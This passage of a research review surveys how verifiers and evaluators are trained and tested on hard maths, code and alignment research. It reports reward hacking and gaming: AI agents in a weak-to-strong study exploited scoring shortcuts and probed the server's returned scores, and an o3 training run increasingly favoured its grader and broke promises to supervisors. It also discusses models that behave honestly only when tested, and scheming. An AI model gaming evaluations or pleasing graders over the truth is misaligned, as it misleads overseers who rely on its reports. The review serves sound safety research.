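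Wen and colleagues found "notable limitations" when AI systems did the higher-order critiques themselves. Their questions were only moderately difficult, so the results for people may not carry over to olympiad proofs. Even if confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it, confirmation helps only after at least one analysis has pointed to the flaw.

A different way of checking may find flaws that more runs of the same check would miss. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. Simpler checking methods missed the flawed statements, while a system that checked each step strictly caught all 10. It also rejected three of the 11 valid proofs, one of them because it did not accept an assumption that experts in the field leave unstated.

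Developers can also send the difficult cases to experts instead of dropping them. In *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a verifier judged each solution several times, and experts labelled the solutions on which its judgements agreed least. They also labelled a small share of the solutions it judged consistently, to guard against overconfidence. This second group matters most for catching flaws that every check misses, because the verifier's judgements agree perfectly in those cases.

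After several rounds and more than 40,000 expert annotations, Wu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter verifier scored 83.1 on their own test of whether solutions contained errors, up from 75.5 for the model it started from. Their reinforcement learning still excluded cases that even experts found ambiguous, which avoids training on unreliable labels but again removes some of the hardest material.

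Adding only uncertain proofs to the training data can also bias a verifier toward one verdict. *AdvancedMathBench* reports that adding such proofs with expert labels raised the detection rate for invalid proofs from 72.1% to 79.8% but lowered the acceptance rate for valid ones from 66.1% to 56.8%. Most of the added proofs were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject too readily. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised the acceptance rate to 81.4% and lowered the detection rate to 77.0%.

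### Successors in 2026

Later systems kept much of DeepSeek's design. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same cycle of writing, checking and revising with a 30-billion-parameter model. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a verifier designed to accept few wrong proofs. With this verifier, the MiniMax-M3 model scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025, matching DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

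NVIDIA's system had the most independent judges, the official graders at IMO 2026, where it took part. They gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own verifier and the outside jury of models had both estimated about 32 points, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the verifier and the jury share.

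The blind spot was fairly mild in this case. The four solved problems account for 28 points, so the models gave the other two proofs about four points out of 14, while the graders gave them two. The search on both problems ran until the deadline, which means the internal panel never accepted either proof. The verifier gave too much partial credit but correctly judged both proofs incomplete.

Moshkov and colleagues still selected mid-difficulty problems to train the solver with reinforcement learning. They kept only problems that Nemotron solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by another model.

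The strongest solvers have since overcome the difficulty with the hardest olympiad problems that Shao and colleagues reported. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 solved every IMO 2026 problem, while weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. Another leading model checked each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the checks.

### Generating harder problems

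A training loop that reuses the same problems eventually runs short of hard ones. A model can write new problems, but if its reward is the solver's failure rate, it can succeed by writing nonsense that nobody can answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model also write a solution. The reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate if a verifier accepts the problem and solution, and zero otherwise.

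The main test used integration problems, where a computer algebra program can easily check a proposed answer exactly by differentiating it. For example, the model started from −1/x and produced the problem of integrating (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x², which takes some ingenuity to solve. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the share of generated problems that were both valid and hard for the solver rose from 27.5% to 58.5%.

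After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter solver got 51.0% of competition integrals right, up from 28.8% at the start. With ordinary GRPO, it got 38.8%. In general mathematics, where a language model had to judge whether problems were valid, the solver reached 69.0%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary GRPO. This advantage was much smaller, but the tasks and the number of rounds also differed.

The verifier let the researchers keep valid problems that the solver never solved. By the third round, these made up 8.7% of the generated pool. But the solver still trained only on problems with pass rates between 10% and 90%. For integrals, Lai and colleagues stored the problems outside that range and remeasured their pass rates after the solver had improved.

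This method makes problems harder to solve, but their answers may be no harder to check. Training a verifier on these integrals would give it little practice at judging long proofs.

### When a formal checker has the answer

A formal proof checker makes such a proof much easier to judge. In Lean, the checker used most widely in this research, people or models write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program tests whether every step follows from the rules. The test doesn't depend on the idea behind the proof, so a surprising argument is no harder to check than a routine one, though a longer proof takes more computing time.

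In December 2026, Google DeepMind published two papers, 261 pages in total, that prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The 1984 conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far unique factorization fails in certain number systems. The proof passed a check in Lean, according to 新智元's *刚刚，谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Lean could check the proof reliably even though nobody had an earlier proof of this case on which to train a verifier.

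If the team with the unproved theorem had a complete Lean proof, Lean could check it, and the learned checker's training range would not matter. The team would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. If the solver wrote its proof in ordinary prose, someone would also have to translate it into Lean, and a failed translation would not show that the original was wrong. Many important tasks cannot be formalized.

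Lean can also help train verifiers that read ordinary prose. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Lean identified the first step that failed, and another model call filtered out failures caused only by the formal language. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation.

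The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates, one on these Lean labels and one on the human labels in PRM800K. On Hard2Verify, the Lean-trained verifier had a balanced accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 63.1% for the PRM800K-trained verifier. On human-graded olympiad proofs, the figures were 66.4% and 57.0%. The Lean-trained verifier did worse on the shorter solutions in ProcessBench, scoring 74.9 against 83.0. Some of its advantage on proofs may come simply from training on proofs, since PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short answers.

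The labels were also less exact than Lean itself. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labelled with the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 26 sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these 26 were correct, but their Lean versions had failed for formal reasons and the filter had misclassified those failures as mathematical errors.

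## Weak supervisors tested on harder maths and code

Some of the labels used to train the LeanPRM verifier were wrong because of filter errors. On the hardest tasks, the more basic problem is that the people or models supplying the labels can't reliably judge the work. Researchers studying *weak-to-strong supervision* test whether a strong model trained on such labels can become more accurate than its supervisor.

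### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed the standard experiment while working at OpenAI. They wanted to study people supervising models more capable than themselves. Since no such models existed, they put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
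2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

In one experiment, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student, a newer vision model, scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so the PGR is 0.42. A less capable student scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels but had a higher PGR, 0.58, because it scored just 63.7% even with correct labels. A high PGR therefore doesn't mean that the student is accurate.

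The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was close to the student in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Reward models did worst, with a PGR that was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

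A student can outperform its supervisor only if it doesn't copy all the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one proof in five at random. The student can't predict these errors, so the rule that best fits the labels is still the one that separates right proofs from wrong ones. If the supervisor instead rejects every proof longer than two pages, the student can learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by including the supervisor's label in every question, so that the student could repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to almost zero.

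They also tried rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method depends on the student already being more accurate than its supervisor, which is plausible for ordinary language tasks but much less certain for a new proof.

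### Wrong labels and missing labels

Weak-to-strong supervision uses labels for every training task, some of them wrong, whereas easy-to-hard generalization uses correct labels for only the easy tasks, as in the MATH experiments by Sun and colleagues.

The team with the new proof faces both problems. Its experts can label simple proofs reliably, but they can't label the new proof at all. They would also make mistakes on difficult proofs, most often on the hardest ones, and a model could learn to repeat any mistakes that followed a pattern.

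Burns and colleagues also ran an easy-to-hard test with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how human players fare against them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. The benefit faded as the gap in difficulty between the training and test puzzles grew. Two years later, Kordi and colleagues found the same pattern using ten levels of difficulty.

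Experiments on both problems usually use tidy data, which may make the methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built less tidy tests for evaluators that had labels only for easy tasks or no labels. One evaluator learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger, then had to judge solutions to school maths problems.

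Some tests added a distraction, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with one of the solutions. Others used training sets made up almost entirely of one kind of example, or mixed in political opinions, which have no correct verdict and should get middling scores. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The evaluators gave verdicts without written reasoning, so ones that reason at length might do better.

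### A filter trained on easier problems

Developers can combine the two kinds of supervision by using easy tasks to learn which of a weak supervisor's labels to believe. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on MATH, where the answers are known, to estimate from the weak supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. They then applied the network to the supervisor's answers to the harder Omni-MATH problems. They trained students with GRPO on the answers the network rated most likely to be right, and tested the students on AIME.

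The students gained about 90% of the improvement that correct labels would have given them. Like the measure Hase and colleagues used, this figure starts from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. Students trained on unfiltered labels already gained 72% to 85%.

The filter helped most when a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor, which solved only 4% of AIME problems, taught a 4-billion-parameter student. The student scored 10.9% before training, 19.6% with unfiltered labels, 22.0% with filtered ones and 22.9% with correct ones. In the other three pairings, the filter added less than one point.

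On Omni-MATH, 31% of the answers the filter kept were wrong. It also kept more answers to easier problems, so, like a pass-rate filter, it left the student with less training on the hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a way to choose a cutoff that keeps the share of wrong labels below a set limit, but it requires some correct labels for the target tasks.

### Agents that searched for better methods

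In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways for a student model to learn from a weaker supervisor. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both were from the Qwen family. The agents proposed methods, trained students, shared their findings and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

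In all three tasks, the student was trained to evaluate work. It chose the better of two chat responses, or decided whether a maths solution or a program was correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. In maths and code, the second set was harder.

| Task | Training data and similar test set | Second test set | PGR of the best agent method |
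|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 |
| Maths solutions | DAPO-Math-17K problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 problems | 0.94 |
| Programs | TACO problems, easy to medium | TACO problems, medium-hard to very hard | 0.47 |

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. The first trains the student on all the weak labels, the second trains it only on labels the supervisor was confident about, and the third draws out the student's own judgements without labels. The fourth, critic training, uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23. Most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2 on the three tasks, not much better than the reward models of 2023.

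The agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. This score is probably somewhat inflated because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep the best result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model.

The maths and code scores are a better test because the agents had developed the methods on chat preferences. The researchers changed the training settings for the new tasks but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, the 0.47 on code was still double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

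Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the judgements the student can make before any training, which were much weaker on code than on maths. The same weakness could be a serious obstacle on the hardest tasks, because a student that can't yet tell a good proof from a bad one has little basis for correcting its supervisor's labels.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and human judgments of which chat responses were helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The method estimates how far to trust each weak label by comparing it with the strong model's own preference, but Sonnet 4's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-letter choice with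 no reasoning.

Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a method that had scored 0.78 on chat preferences. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method on a production model.

### One score for easier and harder tests

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report one PGR per task, which pools the easier and harder test sets, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. The maths and code tests themselves seem well suited to testing whether an evaluator trained on easier material stays reliable on harder material.

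A pooled score can hide a large decline. If the two sets of programs were equal in size and had equal gaps to recover, a PGR of 0.47 could mean 0.47 on both, or 0.84 on the easier set and 0.10 on the harder one. The maths score of 0.94 leaves less room for a decline unless AIME made up only a small part of the test. It may have, since the 2024 and 2025 competitions have only 60 problems in total, though each problem can supply several solutions to judge.

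Even separate PGRs would not show how often the evaluator is wrong. The ceiling is the score of a student trained on correct labels for the easier tasks, and that student may be poor at judging harder ones. If that student judged 65% of very hard programs correctly and the weak supervisor judged 55% correctly, a method that reached 65% would have a perfect PGR of 1 and still misjudge 35% of them.

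### Shortcuts in the maths and code tests

The agents also found ways to score well without teaching the student to judge anything. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In code, they grouped programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also ran some programs against their own tests, which showed whether the programs were correct without any help from the supervisor or the student. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or inferred correct labels from changes in the score the server returned.

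The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so the 0.94 and 0.47 don't come from known cheating. The researchers also had the agents develop their methods only on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit.

The shortcuts still weaken the evidence from maths and code, because methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder test sets. A good score on AIME solutions or very hard programs therefore does not show that a student can judge them. A student trained by a legitimate method might, for example, learn to recognise the style of the models that write the best programs, which would raise its score at every difficulty level. But recognising a strong solver's style would not help the student judge whether the new proof is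 right.

### Critiques from a model that may not know the answer

Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a baseline form of critic training in which a strong model's critiques help a weak model judge. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse these roles in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They argue that a weak model can give useful criticism on tasks it can neither solve nor judge, because it only has to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading. Its critique might be that a condition is missing or that the solver should check a boundary case, and the stronger model then works out the rest.

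In their first experiment, the strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. For AIME, the strong model was Qwen3-8B and the weak model was Qwen3-1.7B. For GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), the strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the weak model was a version with 3.8 billion. In the 16-attempt columns, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right.

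| Test | Alone, 1 attempt | With critique, 1 attempt | Alone, 16 attempts | With critiques, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |

In both comparisons, the AIME gain is two problems out of 60, and both this and the single-attempt gain on GPQA are small enough to be chance. The GPQA gain with 16 attempts is larger, but it is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.

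The gain is largest on IFEval, but much of it may come from the chance to revise rather than the critique's content. Jin and colleagues also gave the strong model a critique that had previously led it to change a right answer to a wrong one, where they could find such a critique. With 16 attempts, the model still scored 88.0% on IFEval, ten points more than without a critique. On GPQA, these critiques removed the whole gain, so their content mattered more there. Having the strong model revise its answer without a critique would have separated the two effects.

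The results also don't directly test the claim about tasks the critic can't solve. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of the AIME problems in one attempt and 73% in at least one of 16 attempts. Jin and colleagues did not report separate results for the problems it failed, so the critiques may have helped mostly on problems it could solve.

In a second experiment, they trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a useful critique, but without seeing one. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak critic comments on each, and the strong model revises them. A filter keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. For each critique that passes, training moves the word-by-word predictions the strong model makes without the critique towards those it makes when it can see it.

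For science questions, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter solver on 129 GPQA questions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. On 121 other questions, the solver's average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% after ten. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 70.2% to a peak of 76.9% in the tenth round. No single version of the model achieved both peaks, and the researchers identified the peaks using the same questions on which they report results. Results on IFEval were steadier, with average accuracy rising from 61.6% to 68.7% by the end of training.

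The filter compares each revised answer with the known solution. Jin and colleagues present their method as suitable for settings that may lack reliable labels, but in this form it would not work without them.

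## Research tasks with no answer key

A formal proof checker could one day settle whether the team's proof of the previously unproved theorem is right. But if the team asks its critic to judge a report concluding that a new AI system is safe to release, no program can settle whether that conclusion is right, and experts could agree on a wrong verdict.

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a developer whose AI agents research whether its next, more capable model is safe. The agents ultimately estimate the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. That estimate depends on many of the fuzzy judgements described earlier, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. If people make systematic errors in these judgements,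 the labels they give an evaluator will contain systematic errors too.

Whole fields have been wrong before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905. They corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety cannot rely on this kind of correction, because a developer that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

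They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human errors. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it.

### The true task and its training proxy

If people cannot reliably label the work itself, a developer can train on a related task that is easier to score. Bowkis and colleagues call this easier task the *training proxy* and the intended one the *true task*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The proxy has an answer key because the developer can run the tests. The same argument applies to an evaluator that judges experiments instead of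 designing them.

Skill at the proxy task, predicting test results, might well carry over to the real task. Both involve predicting how models behave, and a model that learns the proxy may come to understand what drives that behaviour. But the answer key covers only behaviour in tests. Suppose a model tells the truth whenever it recognises a test and lies at other times. A predictor that forecasts a perfect honesty score for this model earns full reward without learning anything about the lies.

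According to Bowkis and colleagues, the case for training on a proxy rests on three claims:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. This link holds when the model moves from training to deployment.
3. Performance itself holds up after that move.

Most of the experiments in earlier sections test only whether performance holds up as problems get harder. For example, researchers moved reward models from easy MATH problems to hard ones but kept the task the same. Harder problems can also weaken the link between a proxy and what it is meant to measure. In ProcessBench, experts found that a right final answer was a much less reliable sign of sound reasoning on olympiad problems than on school maths.

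The experts could measure that decline because they could grade the steps. A developer can only find out whether a proxy works by comparing performance on it with performance on the true task. That comparison is impossible if nobody can score the true task, and if somebody can, the developer could train on those scores directly. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, which are to understand generalization well enough to predict it without measuring it, or to find better ways of evaluating the true task.

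In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a task close to the honesty-test proxy. Forecasters predicted whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. The researchers measured each kind with 200 multiple-choice questions and scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it did not.

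Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and leading models asked for a direct forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. An open model trained on the task reached 0.68. The best system reached 0.80 on new datasets and on models more capable than any it had learned from. In that system, a language model rates how strongly the dataset encourages misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model combines the ratings with past rates.

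The researchers then used these ratings to remove suspect examples from real training data. Models trained on the filtered data usually chose fewer misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended audits, where an automated tester tries to draw out bad behaviour, they did little better than models trained on all the data. The filtering may have had an effect too small for the audits to detect, but it clearly helped only on the kind of test the forecasters had learned to predict.

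### Reporting the truth or predicting the graders

A second problem arises even when every training label is correct. Suppose two evaluators of safety experiments train on 200 experiments of medium difficulty, all of which experts have labeled correctly. One evaluator reports whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and the other predicts how the experts will label it.

They then judge 100 harder experiments, of which 60 are sound and 40 are not. The experts notice the flaws in 10 of the unsound ones. In the other 30, a file name reveals the test to the model being tested, and the experts miss this every time.

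| Evaluator | Training items: matches experts (of 200) | Harder items: matches experts (of 100) | Harder items: correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what is true | 200 | 70 | 100 |
| Predicts the experts | 200 | 100 | 70 |

During training, the two evaluators give the same verdicts and earn the same rewards, so training favours neither. On the harder items, the developer can see only how often each evaluator agrees with the experts, and would choose the wrong one.

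Adding the harder items to the training set would not help. According to the experts' labels, the truthful evaluator is wrong about the 30 leaky experiments on every attempt, so its pass rate on them is zero. A 20–80% filter would drop them as too hard. This would protect the evaluator from 30 wrong labels, but the evaluator would also never earn a reward for finding the leak.

Labels inside the band are rarely perfect either. If the experts had made the same mistake on four of the 200 training items, predicting the experts would have earned four more rewards than reporting the truth. Training would then have favoured the wrong evaluator from the start, an effect that random mistakes would not have.

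Related evidence comes from solvers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader favours one style of code and users favour the opposite, while the other read the reverse. If the copies write code in different styles, the direction of the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the users.

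The documents describe both the grader's and the users' preferences because a model that read only about the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing. A change of style could then be an attempt to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's preferences changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

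*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The full paper gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
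|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together show that the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A developer who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that the model had become more honest during training.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. When they checked it on models deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

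The experiment also tested a solver, and an evaluator might behave differently. A similar test for evaluators would teach one copy that its graders penalise leaky file names and another that they overlook them. If the evaluator reports the truth, both copies should give the same verdicts.

### Reasons to expect transfer anyway

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic about generalization. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning today with the early language models. Models trained on narrow collections of text did poorly on other text, and they generalized only when trained on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it spreads from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. "We already see substantial generalization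 from things that verify to things that don't," he told Patel.

Amodei still has some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. A month earlier, Jan Leike had reported that the same company had made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks. The two statements are compatible if models have improved mainly on fuzzy tasks that people can judge well. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about writing. People can't specify exactly what makes an essay good, but they recognise a good one, so their feedback can be used to train models. Better essays are therefore weak evidence that a model will improve where human feedback is misleading.

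Some evidence supports Amodei's point about breadth. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. For each kind, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also did better in open-ended audits in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

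A broad set of proxies may therefore work where a narrow one fails. But a benchmark determined whether each method worked, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner distinguish this setting from research that only fallible people can judge. A model that behaves well only when observed could also pass an audit.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a different reason for hope. Automating research raises similar evaluation problems in many fields, including research that makes AI more capable, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve them. Carlsmith adds that errors in those fields may matter less, so a solution that works well enough there may not be good enough for safety.

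Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move from training to deployment than about the gap between proxy and true task, because developers have promising ways to handle the move. One is *online learning*, in which the model continues to train on data from deployment. This works well for a proxy with an answer key, because a developer can keep running new honesty tests and correcting the predictor. But the developer can't tell from those corrections whether the tests still measure honesty, so online learning protects performance on the proxy better than it protects the link to the true task.

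### Breaking a judgement into parts

A developer can divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, instead of relying on a proxy. A reviewer who can't assess a whole safety report may be able to check whether one experiment used a fair comparison. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. They point out that some parts will stay fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving test model is to the model the developer wants to release.

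Combining the results from the parts is a separate difficulty. Suppose ten papers each report that the next model passed a different test for scheming. Each test passes 90% of models that are not scheming and 30% of models that are, so one pass triples the odds that the model is not scheming. If the tests err independently, ten passes multiply those odds by about 59,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass. Ten passes then multiply the odds by only about four. An evaluator that overlooked an assumption the papers share could check every paper correctly and still be far too confident about the model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing up judgements don't handle such correlations satisfactorily.

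### Stand-in tests with known answers

Researchers studying these problems today need tasks that resemble the uncheckable ones but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds. The first is a task that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. The non-experts stand in for humanity, and the experts supply the answer key. The second is research completed after a model's training data ends, so the result is known but the model has not seen it.

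Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of the first kind in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Non-expert judges chose between a true and a false statement about a specialised scientific or technological topic. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and chose again. The researchers aimed for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

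Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is encouraging, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one statement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as transfer, but their own statistical test does not rule out chance.

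Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models answered most of the questions correctly without debate, so these questions were a poor stand-in for tasks beyond their ability.

Researchers had begun working with finished research before Bowkis and colleagues proposed it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes a system trained to predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the full test set it reached 77%, while leading models without this training, such as o3, did no better than chance. The system's training labels came from experimental results rather than expert opinion,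 which probably explains how it could outdo the experts.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also trained models to forecast which of two ideas would do better. The main model was Qwen3, whose training cutoff is not public. In an additional test, the researchers ran fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, on results from 2024 onwards. These versions matched or beat GPT-5, even though GPT-5's training data runs to September 2024 and could have included some of the results.

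Other researchers avoid the risk of leaked answers by running new experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning system and measured the effect of each. All five models they tested underestimated large effects. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether an idea would help or hurt. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in results overall, but the share ranged from 94% on classifying toxic comments to 39% on identifying dog breeds. An evaluator's record on one research problem may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on the next, even when both have clear scores.

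Predicting results doesn't guarantee good choices about what to test. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments, forecast whether each would meet a set threshold, and rank them. The forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but the study did not show that choosing a model's top-ranked experiment was better than choosing the one it wrote first. Three other models judged the value of the experiments, so part of the answer key is those models' opinion.

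Models did better when they could learn from results as they went. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same AI research problems and the same coding assistant. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts' scores in less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, and safety assessments lack both features. They also point out that an earlier benchmark of research judgement, TASTE, scores models against experts' preferences. Such a test would reward an evaluator for predicting what experts prefer.

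Bowkis and colleagues also suggest comparing training proxies, which none of these experiments does. A researcher could train several copies of an older model on different proxies, such as predicting honesty tests or checking proofs, and see which copy best judges research completed after its training data ends. Using an older model would leave more finished research to judge.

Such a comparison would still depend on how researchers obtain the answers. They can determine which of two methods worked better by measuring a score, but they have no such score for whether an experiment showed that a model was honest. The answer key for that question would have to come from later researchers' conclusions. *ForeSci* (2026) uses later literature in this way to score forecasts about promising research directions and bottlenecks. If the whole field shares a mistake, later papers may repeat it, and an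 evaluator that agrees with the field would again score higher than one that is right.
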